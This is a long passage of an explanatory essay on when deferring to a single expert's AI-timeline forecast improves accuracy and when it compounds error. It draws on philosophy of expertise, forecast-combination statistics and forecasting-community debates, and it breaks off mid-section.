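# Deferring to whoever has thought most about a question: when it improves a forecast and when it compounds error

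## What it means to defer to whoever has thought most about a question

To defer is to adopt another person's judgement on a question because of who that person is. A patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis, and a visitor follows a local's advice on where to find good coffee. People also defer on forecasts, and they seem to do so often about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress. People who work on AI, or are thinking of doing so, often hear this question, but probably few of them have studied it.

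Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, lists replies that someone asked about their timelines could honestly give. One is "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", which the speaker explains by saying that she seems to have thought about the question more than anyone else. Ajeya Cotra is a researcher whose 2020 report estimated AI timelines by comparing the computation needed to train an AI system with quantities found in biology. Clarke presents the reply as an example of candour, alongside replies from an imagined speaker who had spent half an hour putting his own numbers into Cotra's framework and another who had no view and did not know whom to defer to.

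### Three things people call deference

Aaron Mai, commenting on Clarke's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that "defer" could mean several things. Someone might adopt Cotra's probability outright, move towards it while keeping some weight on their own, or treat her opinion as evidence. In the last case, her opinion counts for the claim if she thinks it more likely than not, and against it if she thinks it less likely. Clarke answered that the forum's usual definition was closest to treating an opinion as evidence.

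Different ways of deferring can move a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose Ben gives an 80% probability to transformative AI by the end of 2040, and Ana, who has studied the question for years, gives it 60%. Ben's forecast drops to 60% if he adopts her number and to 70% if he meets her halfway. But if he treats her opinion as evidence, his forecast rises above 80%, because Ana also thinks the claim is more likely than not, and he now has her reasons (whatever they are) in addition to his own.

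For the size of that rise Mai suggested a rule from the formal literature, which is to multiply the odds. Ben's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and Ana's 60% is odds of 3 to 2. The product is 12 to 2, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. For two probabilities p and q the rule gives pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). With Ben starting at 80% each time, the results look like this:

| Ana's probability | Ben adopts it | Ben meets it halfway | Ben multiplies the odds |
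|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 85% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 86% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 73% |

In the top two rows, multiplying leaves Ben more confident than either of them was at the start. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defended a family of rules with this property in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. They call the property synergy and count it as a merit, which seems right for two people who reached similar conclusions by different routes.

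Multiplying odds is much less appropriate when both people rely on the same evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) builds on Franz Dietrich's result that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying the odds in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If Ben and Ana both got their views from Cotra's report, multiplying their odds counts the report twice. The rule also treats even odds as the neutral point, where nobody knows anything. Two people who each give a one-in-six chance to a six on a fair die both have odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying gives 1 to 25, although neither has told the other anything new. Nobody knows where the neutral point lies for "transformative AI by 2040", so it is hard to say how far this problem affects Ben.

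The multiplying case is therefore better described as pooling evidence. Deference can then mean changing one's forecast to match someone else's, or moving it closer, because the forecast is theirs and not because of their arguments. In the extreme case, full deference, Ben adopts Ana's 60% and gives his own 80% no weight.

It is often hard to tell whether a forecaster is responding to someone's arguments or deferring to the person. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, described a fairly clear case of deference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, had published a post that treated human extinction as nearly certain. Garfinkel noted that the post had a large effect despite containing hardly any substantial argument, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. Most cases are less clear.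 Another commenter on Clarke's post, Emrik, warned that a listener who hears a date together with technical reasons may think he is weighing the reasons when he is only using them as an excuse to accept the date. Clarke admitted to having done this a lot. A rough test is to ask whether the same reasons would have changed the forecast as much if they had come from a stranger.

### What there is to copy

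A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, ideally given as a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. For example, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts a 25% chance on AI being intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

People who defer rarely copy all of that, and usually take only a year. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses an example in *Broad timelines* (2026) that shows how much this leaves out. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a well-known advocate of early dates, published his distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest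 tenths of the probability, stretches from 2027 to some time after 2050. A listener who defers to Kokotajlo by repeating "2030" has his median right but loses the long tail. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary than "4 years".

People who repeat a forecast also tend to leave out the milestone it refers to. Ord's own median of 2038 is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The eight-year gap between his date and Kokotajlo's may come partly from disagreement and partly from forecasting different things. Anyone who averages the two dates, or picks one, needs to know how much of the gap comes from each.

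Another distinction is between independent impressions and all-things-considered views. An independent impression is what a person would believe based only on the evidence and arguments, while an all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. If Ben reads the arguments and settles on a median of 2045, then hears that Ana says 2035 and moves to 2040, his independent impression is 2045 and his all-things-considered view is 2040. In *Independent impressions*, MichaelA (2021) adds that an independent impression may draw on other people's reasons, as far as one knows them, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. MichaelA recommends keeping track of both, using the all-things-considered view to make decisions, and saying which one is being reported.

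Separating one's own view from deference to others is harder than it sounds. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI research and development within five years. He said he usually states numbers close to his view before deference, so that others don't defer to a number that already reflects deference. After deferring, his distribution is a bit wider and its median later. But he could not fully separate the two views, because his own came from talking to many people. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026), from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, uses the vocabulary slightly differently, listing Kokotajlo's all-things-considered distribution separately from the raw output of the group's forecasting model.

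The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a state similar to an independent impression. If a person accepts that the experts are probably right, but the opposite still seems right to her, she is "inclined" towards the opposite. The paper argues that this state should be taken seriously, partly because such inclinations can make inquiring groups more accurate, a benefit that would be at risk if everyone deferred fully.

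A forecaster's track record is their past forecasts compared with what happened, such as forty dated predictions about AI and a list of which came true. Calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a modest achievement. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A person can also be well calibrated by consistently borrowing from good sources, without understanding much themselves.

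### Why people defer, and what makes them hesitate

Cotton-Barratt (2022) argues in *Deferring* that for most questions, one can find a person or institution whose judgement would be better than one's own given the same facts. Anyone who wants accuracy above all, and is willing to find out what that better judgement is, should therefore defer to it. He distinguishes this from deferring to authority, as when an employee follows the boss's plan without believing in it. The two are easy to confuse in practice, and an assumption someone adopts to work with a team can become a belief.

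The most obvious reason to defer is lack of time. *The problem of graceful deference* (Tsvi, 2025) lists many things a person may need to know, from vaccines and tariffs to which car rental firm is good, and observes that one can become expert in any small set of them but not in most. Wei Dai replied that this does not excuse people who make AI risk their career, since they could have become experts on its central questions first. Tsvi answered that each of those questions is hard enough to fill a career. Both have a point, and whether lack of time justifies deferring probably depends on what the forecast is for. Adopting someone else's forecast date is easier to excuse when choosing a pension than when choosing a research programme.

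Experts also have information that an outsider cannot work out by reasoning alone. Outsiders struggle to notice their own mistakes, too, because they lack the knowledge needed to spot them. Reasoning from first principles has a deservedly poor reputation in complicated subjects because it can produce conclusions that follow from their premises but would be mad to act on, such as choosing a country's leaders by lottery. Hardly anyone who says "form your own view" about AI means it literally, since that would require ignoring every existing forecast, learning machine learning from the beginning and building a private model of how computing power will grow.

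However, deference is simplest when experts agree, and they disagree about AI timelines. The field may be too young for anyone to count as an expert in the way that a cardiologist does. Expert consensus has sometimes been badly wrong, and people who reasoned for themselves have caught the error. Someone who copies a forecast without knowing the reasons for it also cannot tell how new evidence should change it. If Ana changes her mind next month, Ben will keep the 60% he copied from her until he hears about it. Cotton-Barratt describes an extreme form of this, in which a person defers to what he imagines an expert would say, based on an article he once read.

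"Defer to the experts" is also incomplete because it doesn't specify whom to defer to. Ben could take the aggregate on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, or Yudkowsky's view, or that of a typical machine learning professor who has thought about the question for twenty minutes. Choosing people with high scores in forecasting tournaments puts calibration and track record first, while choosing the heads of AI companies favours inside information. *Epistemic deference*, a note on Issa Rice's website, distinguishes deference from modesty. A modest person averages the views around him, whereas a deferrer can pick one person and disregard everybody else.

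Taken far enough, this humble reasoning would have Ben choose a forecaster at random. All the well-known forecasters are cleverer than he is and have spent thousands more hours on the question, so they have presumably already weighed any consideration he could use to choose between them. He might as well write their names on the faces of a die, roll it, and plan his career around the result. The proposal is half-joking, but it is not obvious which step is wrong. The best reply seems to be that Ben can choose better than a die would without outthinking the forecasters. He can look at how each one reached a date and which assumptions matter most, and that already means thinking about AI and not only about people. Buck (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, similarly suggests that believing a conclusion on trust can be reasonable, provided one keeps track of the steps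 in the argument that one has not checked.

### Thinking as a stand-in for accuracy

Ben wants an accurate forecast from Ana. He uses the length of time she has visibly spent thinking about the question as a proxy for accuracy, because nobody can check a forecast for 2040 before 2040, and possibly not then either. Ord expects people to have trouble saying in which year AI crossed a threshold even after it has done so, and he notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* already argued that current systems count as artificial general intelligence.

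People who have spent a long time thinking about a question should know the evidence and the objections, which is a reason to defer to them. But they may also have favoured a particular answer before they started. Emrik gave the example of philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. Years of study may have persuaded some of them, but it is more likely that believers are more inclined to take up the subject. Similarly, people who expect AI to arrive soon may be more inclined to spend years working out when.

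Whether deferring makes one person's forecast more accurate is a separate question from how it affects a group in which many people defer. Suppose Ana is as good as Ben hopes, and ten of her colleagues replace their poor guesses with her number. All ten forecasts improve. But a newcomer who asks around the office then hears the same date from eleven people and takes it for something close to a consensus, though it rests on one person's work. Clarke suspected that most beliefs about AI timelines went back to about ten people in this way. Ana could even hear her own opinion back through a chain of borrowing and not recognize it as hers.

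## When one expert's number beats an average: the theory

### Treating someone as an expert

Philosophers have an exact condition for full deference. Ben treats Ana as an expert on a question if, whatever probability she turns out to give, he would adopt the same probability on learning it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapts the term from Gaifman (1988) and illustrates it with a local weather forecaster. When he learns that she gives rain a 60% chance, he gives it 60% too. If P stands for his probabilities, P′ for hers and H for any claim about the weather, the condition is

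P(H | she has P′) = P′(H)

where the upright bar means "given that".

*No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* notes that several other definitions of an expert coincide if the expert is certain of her own probabilities and has all of the deferrer's evidence and more. One of these definitions gives Ben a way to test whether he is treating Ana as an expert before he asks her. His present probability should equal the average of the figures he thinks she might give, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If he is at 80% and expects her to say about 60%, he isn't treating her as an expert, because if he were, he would already be at about 60%.

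The paper's title refers to a further difficulty. Someone who averages the figures of two forecasters who differ cannot be fully deferring to both. Suppose Ben treats both Ana and another forecaster, Carl, as experts, and plans to adopt a fixed weighted average whenever their figures differ. If he hears only that Ana gives 90%, his own forecast must be 90%, so he must expect Carl's figure to average 90% in such cases. Likewise, if he hears only that Carl gives 90%, he must expect Ana's to average 90%. Both expectations can hold for every figure they might give only if he is certain that Ana and Carl will always agree.

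Elga points out that fully deferring to someone involves trusting both her information and her judgement, meaning how she forms opinions from that information. A forecaster may have excellent data but be drunk, or may reason perfectly but lack a fact that the listener has. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain, and that the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. Instead of copying her 5%, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. This is P′(H | X), where P′ is her probability function, H is the hypothesis that it will rain, and X is his extra information. Elga calls someone we defer to in this way a guru.

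The distinction matters for timelines because people often have information that the well-known forecasters lack. Suppose Ben works for a chip maker and knows that a factory important to the whole industry is running two years late. He may rate Ana's judgement far above his own, but he still shouldn't copy her date. He wants the date she would give after hearing about the delay, and the easiest way to get it is to tell her.

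Elga thinks it is rarely right to treat anyone as an expert or a guru. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect advisor wouldn't deserve absolute trust, because nobody can be certain they have picked the right one.

Elga proposes a rule for the more usual case, in which Ben trusts Ana more than himself but not completely. When they disagree, Ben should give himself the same chance of being right that he would have given, before thinking the question through, if asked to suppose that they would disagree. If he would have said 20%, he should still say 20%, however convincing he now finds his own reasoning. To defend the rule, Elga imagines two friends who think each other equally good judges and who watch a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. Without the rule, one of them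 could be 70% confident in his own verdict every time they disagreed. He would end up extremely confident that he was the better judge, though he had learned only that their answers differed. The rule does allow for the circumstances of a disagreement. If two people are splitting the bill for a modest dinner and one gets $28 while the other gets $280, the first can trust his own figure, because before doing the sum he would have expected to be right in any case where his friend's answer struck him as absurd.

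### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Suppose Ben does regard Ana as the better forecaster. He still has his own reasons for thinking that AI will arrive in 2045, and philosophers disagree about what he should do with them. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues that he should set them aside. According to her preemption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons for or against it, not just be added to them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver may be in a hurry and may worry about a fine. He doesn't forget these reasons, but if he accepts the authority of the law, he stops because the law requires it, without weighing them.

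The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, whose account of political authority Zagzebski took as her model. Suppose that Ben is wrong more often than Ana over some range of questions. He makes up his own mind first, then gives her verdict some extra weight if they disagree. When this changes his mind, he makes mistakes at her rate, but when he keeps his own verdict, he still makes them at his own, higher rate. So he can match her accuracy only by following her every time. Zagzebski compares this to betting on a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time, and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green about 75% of the time, so they are right on only about 62.5% of flashes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

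Lackey objects that preemption leaves a person unable to reject an authority who says something outrageous. She imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his testimony replaces all her other reasons, it is rational for her to believe him, despite everything she knows about men and women. One of the tests Zagzebski uses to justify trusting an authority is whether the resulting beliefs would survive one's own conscientious reflection. Lackey objects that someone raised among white supremacists could easily pass this test, because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with.

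A defender of preemption can reply that an expert can lose authority. If a sensible doctor suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating him as an authority, and his opinion then no longer replaces her own reasons. That seems right in this case, but she notices the error because she knows roughly how many pills people take, and that knowledge is one of the reasons his opinion was supposed to replace. The reply works better if she can catch the error using only knowledge from outside medicine, for example by noticing that the doctor is slurring his words.

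Raz's argument is sound for yes-or-no verdicts given without a degree of confidence. If Ana is right on 80% of questions and Ben on 60%, and their mistakes are independent, then Ana is right in 73% of their disagreements, and Ben would be right more often if he always deferred to her. But Ben can do better than Ana if he knows which questions he is better at. Say he is right 90% of the time on the quarter of the questions that concern his own line of work and 50% of the time on the rest, while Ana is right 80% of the time on both kinds. If he keeps his own answers on that quarter and takes hers elsewhere, he will be right 82.5% of the time. Raz could reply that his argument covers only the range in which Ben is worse. That is fair, but Ben then has to work out where that range ends, and it is hard to see how he could do so without consulting the reasons he has set aside.

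Preemption is even harder to defend for forecasts, because they are probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that the thesis gives problematic results when the person and the authority already agree or merely lean the same way. For example, under preemption Ben would have to drop from 80% to Ana's 60%, even if she has separate evidence that supports his view.

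Knowing the arguments can also make an expert's authority redundant, which is roughly the reverse of preemption. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a forum post, illustrates this with a sprinkler that tends to run at night and makes the pavement slippery. Someone who already knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from hearing that it is night. Similarly, true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and those arguments persuade the experts. Someone who knew all the arguments, and could judge them as well as the experts do, would learn nothing more from the experts' agreement. Almost nobody is in that position on AI timelines. Most people know some of the arguments and are unsure how well they have judged them, so both Ana's opinion and their own reasons still tell them something. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* comes to a similar view, that neither replacing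 one's own reasons with an expert's opinion nor adding that opinion to them is right as a general policy.

### The best weight to put on an expert

If the forecast is a date, statistics can say how much weight Ben should give Ana's. Suppose that, over many questions like this one, Ben's errors have a spread (a standard deviation) of s₁ years and Ana's a spread of s₂. Suppose also that neither of them leans early or late on average. Their error correlation, r, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. If Ben puts a weight w on Ana's date and the remaining 1 − w on his own, the mean of his squared errors is

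(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁·s₂

Squaring makes large errors matter more, so that one miss of ten years counts as much as four misses of five. To find the weight that makes this quantity smallest, differentiate it with respect to w and set the result to zero. This gives

w = (s₁² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Forecasters have used weights of this kind since Bates and Granger's work in 1969. A weight of 1 is full deference, and a weight of 0.5 is the plain average.

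Now suppose that Ben's spread is 12 years and Ana's is 6. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight on Ana's date is 144/180, or 0.8, so Ben should move from 2045 to 2037, close to Ana's 2035. The mean squared error is then 28.8, compared with 36 for Ana's date alone and 45 for the plain average. Including Ben's date still helps a little, even though his errors are typically twice as large as Ana's. The table shows what happens as their errors become more correlated.

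| Error correlation r | Best weight on Ana | Error at the best weight | Ana alone | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 28.8 | 36 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 33.75 | 36 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 36 | 63 |

At a correlation of 0.5, Ben should simply copy Ana. To see where this point lies in general, set w to 1 in the formula. The top and bottom of the fraction must then be equal, which requires r·s₁·s₂ = s₂², or

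r = s₂/s₁

For example, suppose Ben once heard Ana explain her forecast and half remembers it, so his date is her date plus some noise of his own. His errors then contain all of hers, and their correlation is exactly s₂/s₁. His forecast adds no information to hers because it differs from hers only by noise. This is probably the best argument for full deference on AI timelines. Many people's views come from a few well-known reports and essays, and someone whose "own view" is a half-remembered version of Ana's report would do better to use the report.

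If the correlation is higher still, the best weight on Ana's date rises above 1. At r = 0.75 it is 1.25, so Ben should start from Ana's 2035 and move away from his own date, to the middle of 2032. Ben exaggerates the errors he shares with Ana, so the gap between their dates gives some evidence of the direction of her error. Trying this with a real timeline would be a bad idea, since it only works if you know the correlation quite precisely.

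Ben doesn't know r, s₁ or s₂ either, but he doesn't need the exact weight. With unrelated errors, any weight on Ana between 0.6 and 1 gives a smaller error than copying her, and any weight between 0.5 and 1.1 gives a smaller error than the plain average. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) proves that, for groups of any size with independent and unbiased estimates, a weighted average is more accurate than the plain average if each member's weight lies between an equal share and that member's best weight. This holds even if the weights rank some members in the wrong order.

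Ben's error is larger if he overrates himself than if he overrates Ana by the same factor. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) models someone who misjudges the ratio between an advisor's error variance (the square of the spread) and his own. In Ben's case the true ratio is 36 to 144, or a quarter. If he thinks it is three-quarters, he gives Ana a weight of 0.57 and his mean squared error is 38.2, slightly worse than copying her. If he errs threefold in Ana's favour instead and thinks the ratio is one-twelfth, he gives her 0.92 and his mean squared error is 31.5.

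People who find weights too fussy can simply choose between copying the more accurate person and averaging. According to Bednarik and Schultze, when the estimates are independent, copying is better if the other person's error variance is more than three times as large, which means a spread about 1.7 times as large. If Ana's spread is 6 years, copying her beats averaging only if Ben's is more than 10.4 years. With an error correlation of 0.5, that threshold drops to 7.8 years.

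### Picking the better judge

So far we have assumed that Ben knows Ana is the better forecaster. In practice he has to guess, and he might guess wrong. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick's PAR model (2009) compares averaging two estimates with picking the one that seems better. The comparison depends on the probability of spotting the better judge, the difference in accuracy between the two, and the redundancy of their information, which give the model its name. Ben can use the model to work out how likely he must be to spot the better judge for picking to beat averaging.

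Take the same two forecasters, with spreads of 6 and 12 years, and suppose Ben picks the better one with probability p. His mean squared error is 36 when he picks correctly and 144 when he doesn't, so on average it is 144 − 108p. The plain average has an error of 45 if r = 0. Picking therefore wins only if p is at least 99/108, or about 92%. If r = 0.5, the error of the average rises to 63 and picking wins from 75% upwards. (Soll and Larrick measured accuracy by the average size of the error without squaring it, which would shift these thresholds somewhat.)

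These thresholds are high, given that one forecaster is twice as good as the other. If the errors are independent, a listener who identifies the better forecaster nine times out of ten would still do slightly worse by picking than by averaging. Picking the worse forecaster leads to large errors, while the average always includes the better one. Soll and Larrick concluded that averaging is the better policy in most situations, though people in experiments often prefer to pick. Picking is better when the difference in accuracy is large and easy to see, especially if the two forecasters share much of their error.

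Ben could also weight the forecasters according to how sure he is. If he is 90% sure that Ana has the smaller spread, the best weight on her is 0.74, which gives him an expected error of 34.6, compared with 46.8 if he picks her and 45 if he averages. Bednarik and Schultze likewise found that weighting beat both picking and averaging over a sizeable range of misjudgements, because weighting never discards the better estimate entirely. Averaging is best when the two judges are close in ability and the listener has a poor idea of the gap between them.

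*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) extended the comparison from two judges to groups of any size. Their model allows for biased and correlated judges, and for a selection process that favours more skilled members. They found that a weighted average of the group is almost always better than trying to pick its best member, unless one can identify that member with certainty.

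### Bracketing and shared bias

Averaging works when people err in opposite directions, which Larrick and Soll called bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006). *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, by Herzog and Hertwig, gives a simple example. The true value is 100, and two people estimate it at 110 and 120. Their average, 115, is off by 15, the same error you would expect from picking one of the two at random. If the second person had said 80, she would have been just as wrong, but the average would be 95, off by 5.

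This example compares averaging with picking a forecaster at random. Averaging does not always beat the better of two forecasters, even when their estimates bracket the truth. Herzog and Hertwig show that averaging an estimate with one on the other side of the truth improves it only if the second estimate's error is less than three times as large. If Ana's date is 5 years too early, averaging it with Ben's helps if his is less than 15 years too late. When both are too early, averaging helps only if Ben is closer to the truth, and then Ana would do even better to copy him.

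Bracketing becomes rarer as errors become more alike. For two unbiased forecasters whose errors follow the normal bell curve, it happens half the time if r = 0 and a third of the time if r = 0.5. But when Herzog and Hertwig asked students in Basel to date events from the 16th to the 19th century, two students' guesses fell on opposite sides of the right date only 17.6% of the time. Even so, averaging with another student's guess reduced the typical student's error by about 7%.

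It can therefore be worth consulting someone less accurate who makes different mistakes. Suppose Ben wants a second opinion to average with Ana's, whose spread is 6 years. Carl is exactly as accurate as Ana, but he learned the subject from her and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Dora's spread is 9 years, but her errors are unrelated to Ana's. Averaging Ana with Carl gives a mean squared error of 34.2, hardly better than Ana's 36 alone, while averaging her with Dora gives 29.25. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that the ideal addition to a crowd tends to err in the opposite direction from everyone else. They compare this to an investor adding an asset that does well when the rest of the portfolio does badly.

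These calculations assumed that nobody leans early or late on average. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging reduces the random error, but no weighted average can remove a bias that everyone shares, because the weights add up to 1. Suppose that Ben and Ana both tend to put AI's arrival 8 years too early. In the example with unrelated errors, this adds 8², or 64, to every mean squared error. The best weight now gives 92.8, Ana alone 100 and the plain average 109. The best weight is still 0.8, but using it reduces the total error by a much smaller percentage than before.

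Adding more people doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If 100 independent forecasters each have a spread of 12 years and a bias of 8 years too early, their plain average has a mean squared error of 65.4, of which only 1.4 is random error. A single forecaster with a spread of 6 years and no bias has a mean squared error of 36, which beats that average. If people's biases differ, averaging can cancel some of them. For example, an environmentalist and a company's own analyst might err in opposite directions about the damage a new factory will do. But people who have learned about AI from the same reports and colleagues may well lean the same way.

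A crowd can also be more accurate than its members and still be badly wrong. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on sports betting in which the information given to participants had biased their predictions. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still did better than the individuals in it. The members of Lackey's insular community could likewise compare notes for years without discovering what they all have wrong. Forecasters can't detect a shared bias by comparing their predicted dates either, since moving every date by 8 years leaves the gaps between them unchanged. They would have to compare the dates with what happened, which is not yet possible for transformative AI.

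## How an outsider can judge who the best forecaster is

Ben needs at least a rough idea of how accurate Ana is to give her forecast a sensible weight. He can't yet check whether her predicted date for transformative AI is right, and her reputation may mislead him. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* warns that the person a group considers its best judge may not be.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Two apparent experts disagree, and a novice has to decide which one to trust. He either has no opinions in their field or doesn't trust the ones he has, and he can't become an expert himself before he must decide. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of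 evidence that might do the same job for experts whose claims rest on reasoning:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people qualified to judge them, including credentials such as degrees
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Trying the five on a distant date

Suppose Ana expects transformative AI in 2035 and Dora expects it in 2060. Ben can't check much of what they say, such as how fast algorithms are improving, but he can watch them debate. If Ana answers every point Dora makes, and Dora has no answer to several of Ana's, Goldman counts that as some evidence that Ana knows more, even though Ben can't tell whether her answers are right. Goldman puts less trust in quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too.

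On AI timelines, this test favours whoever has been arguing longest. After ten years Ana will have heard nearly every objection and have a reply ready, whether or not her predicted date is any good. Emrik, the commenter on Clarke's post, added that arguments pass through filters before they reach a listener. Ana may not mention the counterarguments she knows, and Ben may have ended up talking to her because he went looking for someone who expects AI soon.

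Next, Ben could count how many other experts agree with Ana. Goldman measures the value of an expert's belief by how much likelier she is to hold it if it is true than if it is false. Say Ana would believe in transformative AI by 2040 with probability 80% if it were going to happen and 40% if it weren't. Her belief then doubles the odds. If Carl, who learned the subject from her, believes it too, Ben should multiply the odds again by

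P(Carl believes it | Ana believes it and it is true) / P(Carl believes it | Ana believes it and it is false)

If Carl always follows Ana, his probability of agreeing is 1 whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement adds nothing. The same holds if he follows her 70% of the time regardless of the truth. But if he examines her reasons, and would agree 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, the ratio is 1.5 and together they triple the odds. So Ben should ask whether Carl would have noticed if Ana had made a mistake. Carl could have noticed one by researching the question separately or by reviewing her work critically.

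Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if Carl is good at choosing whom to follow. He would then be more likely to follow Ana when she is right, so his support would give Ben some evidence that she is. That seems correct, but it only helps if Ben has some reason to think Carl chooses well.

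Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because they show that established authorities were satisfied with a person's methods and basic knowledge. There is no degree in forecasting AI timelines, and the closest credentials, such as a professorship in machine learning or a job at an AI company, mostly show that someone can do AI research.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI timelines, though, Ben will find interests on every side. Someone running an AI company can raise money more easily if investors expect results soon, a researcher on AI risk gets more attention if the danger is close, and a critic who has spent years calling AI overhyped would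 be embarrassed if advanced AI arrived early. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is a bigger problem than one person's financial interest, because it is hard for an outsider to see and also affects the other experts he might consult.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 can't tell whether it is true, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on the day will be able to. An outsider who sees astronomers get many such claims right can infer, without learning any astronomy, that they know something he doesn't. The outsider can also extend some of this trust to the people those astronomers trained.

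Ben can't do this for transformative AI itself, which will arrive at most once. Even when the date is known, one correct forecast will be weak evidence of skill. If thirty forecasters each pick a different year from 2030 to 2059, and AI arrives in that period, one of them will be exactly right even if they all guessed. Ben would have to rely on shorter-term forecasts, since a forecaster can make many of them, and hope that people who are good at forecasting next year's AI are also good at forecasting AI in 2040.

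Time spent thinking about a question isn't one of Goldman's five sources, but his distinction between primary and secondary questions helps to show what kind of expertise it produces. Primary questions are the ones a field's researchers want to answer, such as when transformative AI will arrive. Secondary questions are about the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent people make of them. Someone who knows the secondary questions thoroughly but is largely wrong about the primary ones is an expert only in a weak sense. Years of thinking about timelines will almost certainly make Ana an expert in this weak sense. Ben can reasonably ask her what the arguments are, but her knowledge of them doesn't by itself justify copying her date.

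### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), looks at fields where outsiders can't check track records at all. Many other fields have tests that anyone can understand. You can test a self-described expert axe-thrower by asking them to hit a target. Most people can't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so they have reason to trust the profession and its licences. Outsiders can't judge particle physics this way, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work.

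A cognitive island is a field with no such test of its own and no connection to a field that has one, so only an expert can recognise another expert there. Nguyen thinks morality and the arts are likely examples. He also suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for a field where tests exist but are obscure or difficult, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

Outsiders seem able to check forecasts about AI timelines only in part. Ben can see whether AI systems can now do what Ana said they would, and whether companies built the data centres she expected. He will find it much harder to judge what this implies about 2040, because Ana and Dora disagree about that.

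Michael Cholbi argued that expert advice on morality is useless, since the people who need it can't recognise an expert and experts don't need it. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between. Someone who knows he has a blind spot can judge a friend on the matters he does see clearly, and then trust her on the rest. If Ben works for a chip maker, he could check what Ana says about chips and, if she gets it right, trust her more on algorithms. People can even recognise someone better than themselves. Nguyen imagines an adviser who keeps raising arguments that he hadn't thought of and that he finds, on reflection, better than his own.

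### How one bad choice of guide leads to others

All these methods depend on Ben's own judgement, so they can go badly wrong if it is poor. Suppose he wrongly assumes that AI progress depends almost entirely on computing power. He reads Ana, who shares the assumption, and Dora, who expects a shortage of data to slow progress. Ana seems to him to address the main issue and Dora seems to miss the point, so he defers to Ana.

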